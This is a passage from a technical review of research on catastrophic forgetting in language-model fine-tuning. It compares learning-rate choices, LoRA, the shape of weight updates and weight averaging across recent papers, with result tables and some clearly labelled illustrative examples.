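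The team could also reproduce Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned most. An invented example shows how, with each cell giving new skill first and retained ability second.

| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 / 65 | 50 / 64 |
| Medium | 60 / 63 | 56 / 62 |
| High | 62 / 52 | 58 / 59 |

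For every LoRA result in the table, some full fine-tuning result is better on both learning and retention. For example, full fine-tuning at the medium rate beats LoRA at the high rate. A researcher who compared the methods only at the high rate, where both learn most, would miss this. Full fine-tuning scores 62 on learning and 52 on retention there, while LoRA scores 58 and 59, so the researcher would conclude that LoRA gives up some learning for better retention.

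The paper's explanation for optimizer-model consistency starts from one weight matrix, whose update is ΔW. If x is the matrix's input when the model reads pretraining text, forgetting is roughly proportional to the average squared length of ΔWx. Each entry of ΔWx can be no larger than

(largest entry of ΔW) × (sum of the absolute entries of x)

AdamW changes most weights by similar amounts, so no entry of ΔW is much larger than the rest. Models pretrained with AdamW also tend to have sparse inputs, with a few large entries and many near zero, which keeps the sum small. Muon limits a different measure of the update's size, which suits the denser inputs of models pretrained with Muon.

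The proof assumes that limits of this kind are close to the actual values, and its result holds only up to a constant factor. The paper adds, without a separate proof, that LoRA's structure prevents it from making the best update.

On Llama-2-7B, the team trained only on math, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning did about as well as LoRA. The experiments left out instruction tuning on code, where LoRA did best, with an 18.5-point lead in retention at equal skill. They therefore don't show whether a smaller learning rate for full fine-tuning would close that gap.

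### Why larger steps forget more

Joshi and colleagues tracked in several ways how far the weights moved during training, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for why a smaller learning rate reduces forgetting, which is that small steps leave the weights closer to where they started.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked at what happens inside the model. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and used six multiple-choice tests to measure abilities the models had before fine-tuning.

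Among models with equal training loss, those trained at a higher learning rate scored lower on the abilities they had before fine-tuning. Matching the loss was meant to separate the effect of the rate from that of the amount of learning.

Rofin and colleagues then measured how far the models' internal features had drifted. At a given layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and these lists vary mainly along certain directions. The researchers found these directions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average angle between the two sets, which is zero if fine-tuning leaves the directions unchanged. At equal training loss, the average angle was larger at higher learning rates.

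Within each of the first 100 steps, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. A longer step therefore causes more drift for each unit of loss it removes.

Suppose a step of size a reduces the loss by 2a − a² and causes a drift of a. The loss along the step's direction is then lowest at a = 1.

| Step size | Loss reduction | Drift | Drift per unit of loss reduction |
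|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

Halving the largest step cuts the drift for a given amount of learning by a third. Further reductions help less and less, since the last column never falls below 0.5. The loss reduction follows the same formula as the gain kept in weight averaging. But averaging shortens the whole update once, after training, while a lower rate shortens every step, and the direction is recomputed after each one.

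The evidence has two main gaps. Rofin and colleagues matched models by training loss, which does not measure how well they answer new prompts. When they trained on Tülu 3, a broader instruction collection, the models forgot quickly at the start and then changed little, so the curves were nearly flat.

### How pretraining affects the safe rate

A learning rate that is safe for one model can harm another. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

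Suppose the curvature in some direction is c and the weights are a distance d from the minimum. The gradient is then cd, and a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η leaves the weights at a distance of

d − ηcd = (1 − ηc)d

The distance shrinks only if ηc is less than 2, so training is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about this limit and then stays there. Halving the learning rate η doubles the limit, and developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining.

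Exact sharpness takes too much compute to calculate for a large model, so the researchers estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the exact value.

The researchers estimated sharpness for pretraining checkpoints from five models. Two of them, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during that phase and jumped when the learning rate fell. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting also jumped for checkpoints from the point where the pretraining rate fell. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect on each step as raising the fine-tuning learning rate.

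This suggests that the lower rate late in pretraining causes sharpness, which causes forgetting. But a direct test did not support the link between the lower rate and sharpness. The team continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. They suggest that the runs were too short or that the switch to different pretraining data interfered, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

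If sharpness matters, researchers can't use the same low learning rate for every model. A fair comparison needs a new learning-rate sweep for each starting model, including different checkpoints of the same model.

### Changing the rate with the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that uses small steps while the training loss is high and larger ones as it falls. They base it on a limit for how much one step of plain gradient descent can raise the loss on old tasks:

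increase in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

L is the current training loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof first bounds a step's effect on old predictions in terms of the step's length, which is η times the size of the gradient. It then shows that the gradient is at most a constant times √L. For small steps, the first term matters most, and a learning rate proportional to 1/√L keeps it constant. FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 0.00005. Below that cap, the rate quadruples as the loss falls from 4 to 0.25.

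The team tested FINCH on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three tasks: learning facts about fictional authors, answering chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. The table shows Qwen3-4B's score on each new task, then its average change on four older tests. For Galician, the score compares the model with its original version, and 50 means no difference.

| Method | Author facts | Chemistry | Galician |
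|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / 0 | 29.2 / 0 | 50.0 / 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 62.5 / −10.9 | 89.0 / −14.3 |
| SFT at a small fixed rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 77.5 / −0.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 51.7 / −2.1 | 90.5 / −13.4 |
| Averaging (α = 0.5) | 82.5 / −15.7 | 56.7 / −11.0 | 85.5 / −15.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 65.0 / −1.6 | 90.0 / −2.4 |

FINCH learned about as much as ordinary SFT in all three tasks, and Prashant and colleagues report 93% less forgetting across both models. That figure lets gains in some settings offset losses in others, and the reduction is 91% if only the losses are counted.

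These results support the view that controlling the learning rate can be enough, but they count against the simplest way of doing so, which is to use a small fixed rate. With such a rate, Qwen3-4B gained only 12.3 points on the author facts, compared with 30.0 for ordinary SFT. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the team chose the highest rate that kept forgetting below 2 points on validation tests. A rate between that one and the ordinary one might have given a better compromise between learning and forgetting.

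The team's test of LoRA was also weak. They tried learning rates of 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, and only the lowest is within the range that *Optimizer-Model Consistency* used for LoRA on Llama-2-7B (0.00005 to 0.0005).

It is less clear why FINCH works. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so a high loss does not necessarily lead to a longer step. The timing of FINCH's smallest steps may matter more. FINCH takes them early in fine-tuning, when most of the extra drift at high learning rates appeared in Rofin and colleagues' experiments.

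### What small steps cost

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until the models reached a set loss. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting but took more steps, about ten times as many at a tenth of the rate. Below a certain rate, training took longer without further reducing forgetting. Mixing in text that the model had generated before fine-tuning allowed a high rate without much forgetting.

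Smaller batches can reduce the number of extra passes a low learning rate needs, because they give more steps for the same amount of data. Joshi and colleagues used them to keep their low-rate runs to two passes.

Some tasks seem to need higher rates, though. On bar exam questions, the best combination of settings for ordinary SFT in the sweep by Joshi and colleagues gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older abilities. With that loss limited to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. Self-distillation fine-tuning gained 18.5 points under the same limit. In this method, the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct one. Both methods had a full sweep of learning rates, so poor tuning of ordinary SFT does not explain the gap.

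Longer training may not make up for a low learning rate. In the chemistry experiments, a third pass at a low rate added little, and the total gains were still smaller than those from two passes at a higher rate.

The bar exam and the author facts both reward memorization. Many of the exam's test questions reword questions from the training set, and the author facts are entirely new to the model. A smaller learning rate may work less well when a model has to memorize new information than when it has to change how it uses what it knows. If so, it should suit much of alignment training, which mostly teaches a style of answering. But the experiments were not designed to test this.

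The amount of forgetting measured also depends on which old abilities are tested. At the highest learning rate Joshi et al. tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes an answer, such as code and math, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Rofin et al. and Biderman et al. measured retention only with fixed-option tests, so they may have missed much of the damage from high rates.

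Finding a good learning rate takes more work than training at a low one, because developers have to train several models and test each for both old and new abilities. Joshi and colleagues found a shortcut that tests four combinations instead of 21. On a score that weights learning and retention equally, the shortcut matched the full sweep for chemistry and tool use but did 2.7 points worse for the bar exam.

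### Averaging has not had the same test

No one seems to have compared the full trade-off curve of averaging with a full learning-rate sweep in a language model. Lin and colleagues traced a curve for averaging but started from models trained at a single learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* includes a learning-rate sweep but not averaging.

Prashant and colleagues came closest, trying six learning rates for averaging, but they always used a mixing share of 0.5 and reported the model that did best on the new task. These choices probably explain why averaging caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT on all three tasks in the table. Averaging at that share halves the update, so selecting for performance on the new task favors high learning rates, which produce larger updates. The result is only weak evidence of what averaging could do at a moderate rate or with a smaller share.

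A fair test would be to train a model at a range of learning rates, average each result with the starting model in several proportions, and plot all the models by how well they learned the new skill and how much they retained of their original abilities. If averaging mainly repairs damage from a learning rate that was too high, the averaged models should do no better than the best unaveraged ones. If it has a further benefit, some averaged models should retain more than any unaveraged model that learned the new skill equally well.

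Such a test is most needed for preference training, because the experiments in this section that favor low rates all used SFT, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lu and colleagues tried six rates for ordinary DPO and found no forgetting on average, which fits the skeptics' view. But they didn't track how forgetting changed with the rate, and DPO may not behave like RLHF with a reward model.

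Even if a lower learning rate works as well, averaging has the practical advantage that it can help after training. Someone who downloads a finished model can't change the rate its developer used, but can average it with an earlier version if the developer has released one. A developer who discovers forgetting after an expensive run can do the same.

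## Does the shape of an update matter, or only its size?

If forgetting depends only on the size of an update, then weight averaging, LoRA and small learning rates are interchangeable ways to keep the update small, and developers can choose whichever takes the least compute. If forgetting also depends on the update's direction, some updates will cause less forgetting than others of the same size.

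The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a small update to a model at a minimum of its old loss,

forgetting ≈ ½ h × length²

where h is the curvature of the old loss in the update's direction. Only length matters if h is about the same for every update that fine-tuning is likely to produce. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in these terms: forgetting is proportional to how far an update moves the model, and low-rank updates move it less. But Joshi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in distance between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Lin and colleagues also got different trade-off curves from averaging different blocks of layers.

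### Directions inside a weight matrix

Most research on the shape of updates uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, v, and adds one output pattern, u. These patterns are the singular vectors, and the singular value s is the strength of the part. The sum runs from the strongest part to the weakest.

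The squared length of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, so updates of equal length can have very different shapes. An update with one nonzero singular value of 3 has a length of 3, and so does an update with 900 singular values of 0.1, because 900 × 0.1² = 9. If the tenth-largest singular value of the original matrix is 2, the concentrated update can put a new direction among the ten strongest, while the spread-out update cannot change any singular value by more than 0.1.

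### New directions in LoRA models

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which they called intruder dimensions. They compared each of the strongest singular vectors after training with all the original ones, and counted it as an intruder if it pointed in a clearly different direction from every one. A vector can do this even though the original vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original vectors has a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of only 1/64 with each.

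The study covered RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model used mainly to classify text, and several Llama models, including those Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and math. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

Yet LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, at about the same accuracy on the new tasks. Intruder dimensions therefore can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets more, but they might explain why some LoRA models forget more than others. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised LoRA's learning rate on one task, accuracy stayed similar, but intruder dimensions and forgetting increased together (rank correlation 0.97). At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing the scale constant c at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also led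 to more intruder dimensions and forgetting at high ranks.

Higher learning rates probably made the updates larger too, so this correlation can't separate the effect of shape from that of size. For a more direct test, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of trained models. The table lists the percentage change in accuracy on the new task, followed by the percentage change in forgetting, for Llama-2-7B.

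| Training and rank | Intruder kept at 70% | Intruder kept at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Math, rank 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Math, rank 64 | +0.3 / −14.2 | −5.8 / −29.1 |
| Math, rank 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Code, rank 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

Weakening the intruder dimensions always reduced forgetting, often with little loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. As a control, the researchers weakened original directions of similar strength in RoBERTa, and forgetting increased. They concluded that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

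This control doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the update, because weakening an original direction damages the pretrained model, while weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. A better control would undo part of the update equally in every direction, as weight averaging does. By the simple calculation used earlier for averaging, cutting forgetting by 28.2% takes a mixing share of 0.85 and loses 2.3% of the gain. Weakening the intruders at rank 16 on math cut forgetting by the same amount and lowered accuracy by 2.7%. With the intruders weakened to 30%, the loss on math was smaller than the calculation predicts for averaging at rank 256 (0.1% rather than 3.4%) but larger at rank 16 (15.0% rather than 7.2%). Intruder dimensions clearly contribute to forgetting, but targeting them may be no better than averaging.

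Intruder dimensions may be more of a problem when training has several stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, adding each LoRA update to the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Pandey found the opposite with a similar model, but LoRA had barely learned the tasks in that experiment. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment, LoRA learned them about as well as full fine-tuning did.

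### Six methods compared

In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 math or coding examples with six methods that restrict the update:

- LoRA.
- DoRA, a version of LoRA that learns the length of each matrix row separately.
- PiSSA, which starts LoRA from the strongest directions of the original matrix.
- MiLoRA, which starts LoRA from the weakest directions.
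- OFT and HRA, which rotate the original matrix and leave its singular values almost unchanged.

Each method used the best of five learning rates and was trained with three random seeds. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. A rise of 0.05 means the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability on average.

LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, with the lowest average forgetting in 6 of the 8 language settings. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot test the finding in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning offers a better trade-off than LoRA.

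One of the two exceptions shows that size matters. In Qwen's math training, the best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at rank 7 but 0.00001 at rank 14. Both models scored about 83%, but the rank-7 update was 54 times as large and caused 12 times as much forgetting, the worst result of the six methods at that budget.

The paper's figures also allow a rough comparison of updates of similar length. The table shows these figures for Llama's math training at the largest budget, with length given as a percentage of the original weights' length.

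| Method | Length of update | Math accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 3.5% | 71.8% | 0.037 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | 71.9% | 0.049 |
| DoRA | 3.7% | 72.0% | 0.051 |
| MiLoRA | 3.3% | 70.7% | 0.094 |
| PiSSA | 1.1% | 70.3% | 0.065 |
| HRA | 6.9% | 71.0% | 0.099 |

Length alone can't explain how much forgetting these updates caused. MiLoRA's update was slightly shorter than OFT's, and the model learned slightly less from it, yet it caused about 2.6 times as much forgetting. PiSSA's update was less than a third as long as LoRA's but caused a third more forgetting.

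The study covers only one model and one task, and it was not designed to compare updates of equal length. A cleaner experiment, which no one seems to have run, would fix the length in advance, train with each method at several learning rates, and compare only models with equal scores on the new task. It would also include full fine-tuning and averaged models whose updates have been shrunk to the chosen length. Any remaining difference in forgetting would come from the shape of the update.

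### Which directions matter

Li, Lu and Liu found that how well an update preserved the geometry of the original weights did not predict retention, contrary to the theory that preserving it reduces harm. Geometry here means the weights' singular values and the angles between matrix rows, both of which OFT is designed to preserve. LoRA also left the singular values nearly unchanged, though it was not designed to. On Llama at the largest budget, PiSSA preserved the angles better than LoRA but caused more forgetting.

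Changes to the original model's strongest directions were a better guide to forgetting. The researchers divided each matrix's singular vectors into the strongest, middle and weakest thirds, then restored one third at a time to its original state. Restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting the most on average for every method and setting. At the largest budget, it undid about half of LoRA's forgetting on Llama and two-thirds on Qwen.

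Restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting most even in 17 settings, three of them with an image generator, where restoring one of the other thirds changed the weights more. So the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

It was not a reliable remedy, however. LoRA's math accuracy fell by only 1 point on Qwen but by 27 points on Llama. PiSSA lost nearly all its accuracy on both models. The strongest directions often accounted for much of the new skill as well as the forgetting.

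Protecting these directions during training may work better. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) identifies the few directions in each matrix that stand out from what a random matrix would contain. Protecting them reduced forgetting more than protecting an equal number of other directions, though it slightly reduced new learning. The method needs only the weights, not the old training data. But each new task adds more directions to protect, which leaves less room for later updates.

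### Conflict with earlier updates

The same update may also do more harm to one model than to another, depending on what each has already learned. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sequences of tasks, including one of 14 academic subjects. For each update Δ to a matrix, they calculated

C = ΔᵀΔ

which records the input directions the update acts on and how strongly. Their measure of conflict between two updates is 0 if the updates have the same C and 1 if they act on entirely separate directions.

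Conflict between individual tasks predicted forgetting poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The length of the update predicted it better, at 0.48. Comparing new updates with all the changes the model had accumulated predicted it best of the three, at 0.59, but this correlation was much higher in the largest model (0.86) than in the smallest (0.16).

These results suggest that direction matters, but the measure also depends on size. Two updates in the same direction with lengths of 1 and 4 have a conflict of (4 − 1)² / (1 + 16) = 0.53. The measure also does not depend on an update's sign. An update and its reverse have the same C, so their conflict is zero even though one undoes the other. Both forgetting and accumulated change also tend to grow as a model learns more tasks, which could produce part of the correlation.

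Wang and colleagues used the measure in a merging method that corrects each layer more strongly when conflict is high. On the smallest model, ignoring conflict when applying the correction lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the measure had little practical value in that test.

*MixSD* (2026) gives stronger evidence against length as a predictor. It weights each change by how sensitive the model's original predictions are to that change, much as elastic weight consolidation does. This weighted measure correlated with forgetting far more strongly than length alone. A strong correlation is expected, because the weighted measure approximates the formula for forgetting at the start of this section. But if h had been about the same for every update, length alone should have correlated about as strongly.

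The paper mainly proposes changing the training text. The model first sees a new fact in its prompt and restates it in its own words, then trains on the restatement. Qwen3-4B learned 99% of a set of invented facts this way and averaged 76.4% on five ability tests. With ordinary SFT, it learned all the facts, but its average fell from 82.6% before training to 43.2%. The advantage over ordinary SFT may come partly from the size of the update, since Ren and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers also made the update smaller.

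Another option is to measure an update's size by how much it changes the model's outputs. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared two optimizers for reinforcement learning that produced differently shaped updates. The KL divergence between the models' outputs before and after training was a better indicator of forgetting than the learning rate or the length of the update. This is consistent with direction mattering, because two updates of equal length but different direction can change the outputs by very different amounts.

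### Lost abilities and suppressed ones

A lower score may mean that a model has lost an ability, or only that it has stopped using it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made this distinction in 2023. Later studies also recovered apparently forgotten abilities by changing the prompt or examining the model's internal features.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of forgetting separately. They trained small models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models quickly stopped producing the other three expansions but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. The models lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

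The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate η. The optimizer, Adam, changes each weight by roughly η per step. If successive changes point the same way, the total after t steps is about ηt. If they are random, they partly cancel and the total is about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

D/η for a steady push

D²/η² for random drift

Suppression followed the first pattern and the loss of internal features followed the second, so random noise in the training steps seems to have caused the slower loss. The internal features still decayed at the same pace when the researchers removed the steady push against the deleted expansions.

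These relationships offer another reason why small learning rates might reduce forgetting. At a tenth of the rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps, but the random drift over those steps is only 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32 times as large. This would fit the smaller changes in internal features that Rofin and colleagues found at low rates.

The same two stages appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, while its internal features for French deteriorated later. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that deterioration, but relearned it much more slowly afterwards. The evidence from larger models is weaker. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with up to 1.5 billion weights on particular formatting styles, they saw a separation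 between the two stages only in some cases.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found something similar for facts taught to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. After further training, a model sometimes failed to answer a question about a fact but still gave the correct answer a raised probability.

Luo and colleagues did not test weight averaging, so we can only infer how it would affect the two kinds of forgetting. They found that a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights could preserve the internal features without changing the early suppression. Averaging also moves the weights toward the earlier model, but only after training. If an ability is only suppressed, a small move back may restore it. The same move could also restore unwanted behavior that alignment had suppressed, since the features behind that behavior may be intact too. If drift has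 already damaged the features, averaging would probably have to undo more of the update and give up more of the new learning.

Merging separate runs, as WARP does, should reduce the drift further, since random changes from different runs partly cancel.

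## Do the remedies work on current post-training pipelines?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers fine-tuned for an experiment, usually in a single stage. Developers train released models in several stages and on far more data. That training may already avoid most of the forgetting, leaving little for a remedy to recover, or it may move the weights too far for averaging to work.

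### How much released models forget

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 released models with the checkpoints their developers had started from, using multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The models have 3 to 32 billion parameters and come mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows selected results, given as the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, corrected for guessing.

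| Training | Resulting model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker-7B | 12.6% | 7.7% |
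| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Code reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

The team describes most losses as low to moderate, and smaller than research on continual learning had suggested. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting in the question groups the team labeled culture and knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions. It lost only 7.3% of the math questions and gained 19.3%.

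The labels "Culture" and "Knowledge" are broader than the tests they cover. Culture consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending movies. Knowledge includes two sets of factual questions from MMLU, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. So a large loss in these groups is weak evidence that a model has forgotten facts about the world.

Harmon and colleagues don't estimate how much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. But only four models forgot more than 13%, and the team's reading of individual answers points to format problems in three of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (21.4%) followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. The two Nemotron models (17.7% and 14.9%) often put their answers inside Python code. The fourth, OpenMath2 (28.8%), lost 17.1% of the math questions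 and gained only 6.9%. This is a strange result for a model trained on math, so it probably also failed often to give its answer in the expected form.

### Averaging released models with their predecessors

Harmon and colleagues then averaged three of the fine-tuned models with earlier checkpoints. Their α is the earlier model's share, while the mixing share in this report is the fine-tuned model's, so their α of 0.2 is a mixing share of 0.8 here. The table gives accuracy for linear averages, in percent and corrected for guessing. It gives a range where the paper's comparisons use slightly different questions or scoring.

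| Fine-tuned model | Earlier model alone | Fine-tuned model alone | Average, share 0.2 | Average, share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 | 54 | 53–54 | 55–56 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 66 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 64–68 | 64–67 | 32 | 25 |

They conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting, and that mixing in even a small share of the earlier checkpoint made two of the three models worse. The three results differ considerably, though.

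Averaging failed with OpenThinker3. Both original models scored around 65%, but the averaged models often repeated words or phrases and never reached a final answer. Even a share of 0.2 cut accuracy by half. The simple calculation used earlier rules out this failure because it assumes that the loss curves smoothly between the two models, but here there must be a region of high loss between them.

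Averaging was modestly successful on OpenThinker-7B. The average with a share of 0.2 scored higher on MMLU than either original model. On MMLU's math questions, reasoning training had raised accuracy from 65.3% to 72.1%, and the average kept most of that gain, at 70.1%. These questions are easier than the problems reasoning models train on, so the average may have lost more skill on hard problems.

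The result for Qwen2.5-Coder looks more like an exchange of abilities than a general decline. The paper's captions describe merging the general Qwen2.5 model with the coding model, but the two original models' scores match those of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before and after instruction tuning, so the merge probably used that pair. With a share of 0.8, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 46.8% on culture and from 29.4% to 39.1% on language, but fell from 58.9% to 45.0% on math. The merge therefore recovered part of the culture and language accuracy lost in instruction tuning but erased the gain in math.

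It is surprising that the average lost the whole math gain at a share of 0.8, and the labels for this pair may be reversed. The average labeled as 80% fine-tuned weights gave different results from the fine-tuned model on 19.5% of questions, but from the earlier model on only 10.9%. Spherical interpolation did worse than linear averaging, with accuracies of 49% and 44%.

### Why the results differ from the earlier ones

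Lin and colleagues had found averaging to be one of the best remedies for the alignment tax. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they merged only two checkpoints, while other studies often merged eight or more, and because their checkpoints may have drifted further apart. The results might also differ because the models had trained on code and reasoning rather than on preferences, or because one of the earlier checkpoints had not learned a chat format, although the paper proposes neither explanation.

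The number of models can't be the whole explanation, since Lin and colleagues also averaged only two. But in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) found that the number does matter when the models are unrelated fine-tuned versions of one starting model. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, for purposes ranging from finance to Italian. They merged random subsets with six methods and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks.

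Only the method labeled task arithmetic in the study gave reliable gains. With the study's settings, it is the same as averaging the fine-tuned models. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the length of the averaged update relative to a single update, assuming all updates are equally long and perpendicular to each other.

| Models averaged | Merges that beat the starting model | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Length of update |
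|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.11 | 100% |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | 71% |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | 41% |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | 29% |

Merging two models was about as likely to hurt as to help. Merging six or more always helped, but only by about a point. Hitit and colleagues found that the updates were nearly perpendicular, so much of each one canceled out in the average and the result stayed close to the starting model. When they summed the updates instead, accuracy fell quickly as they scaled up the sum. Averaging more models therefore works partly like choosing a smaller mixing share. The benchmarks also don't show how much of each model's special skill survived, so we can't tell whether these merges improved the trade-off or just undid most of the fine-tuning.

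The evidence for drift is better. OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B were both trained on worked reasoning, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenThinker3 trained on a much larger dataset, so its weights probably moved further, and only its averages collapsed. Harmon and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved. When Hitit and colleagues measured this for different merging methods, the two that moved the weights furthest also lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 2.4 and 5.4 points with 12 models. These two methods also changed the shape of the updates, so distance may not be the only cause.

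OpenThinker-7B shows that reasoning training does not prevent averaging from working. But none of the three pairs isolates preference training, so the test doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues.

A missing chat format could have hurt only the Qwen2.5-Coder averages, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the SFT model that Lin and colleagues averaged with had both already been trained to hold a conversation. Averaging with a model that has only been pretrained may make the averaged model less likely to answer in the requested format, which would lower its multiple-choice score and could be mistaken for forgetting.

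### A case where averaging restored instruction following

Averaging can restore that habit when the earlier model follows instructions better. Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, studied NatureLM-audio, which identifies animals from recordings. Its developers made it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for about 2 million steps, mostly on animal sounds. Its accuracy was 60% to 80% when a prompt asked for either the common or the scientific name of a species, but 6% to 12% when a prompt asked for both.

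Marincione and colleagues averaged the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original Llama, which for LoRA just means scaling down the update. Scaling it to about 0.7 of its full size raised accuracy on the combined prompt from 6% to 45% for marine mammals and from 12% to 63% for birds. Below 0.5, accuracy fell sharply as the model lost its knowledge of animal sounds.

Averaging raised the F1 score from 0.09 to 0.28 on species from families absent from the model's training data, with 40 possible answers listed in the prompt. With only two possible species, the original NatureLM-audio rarely confused them but often gave an answer that was not on the list. These off-list answers disappeared as NatureLM-audio's share of the averaged weights fell to about 0.4.

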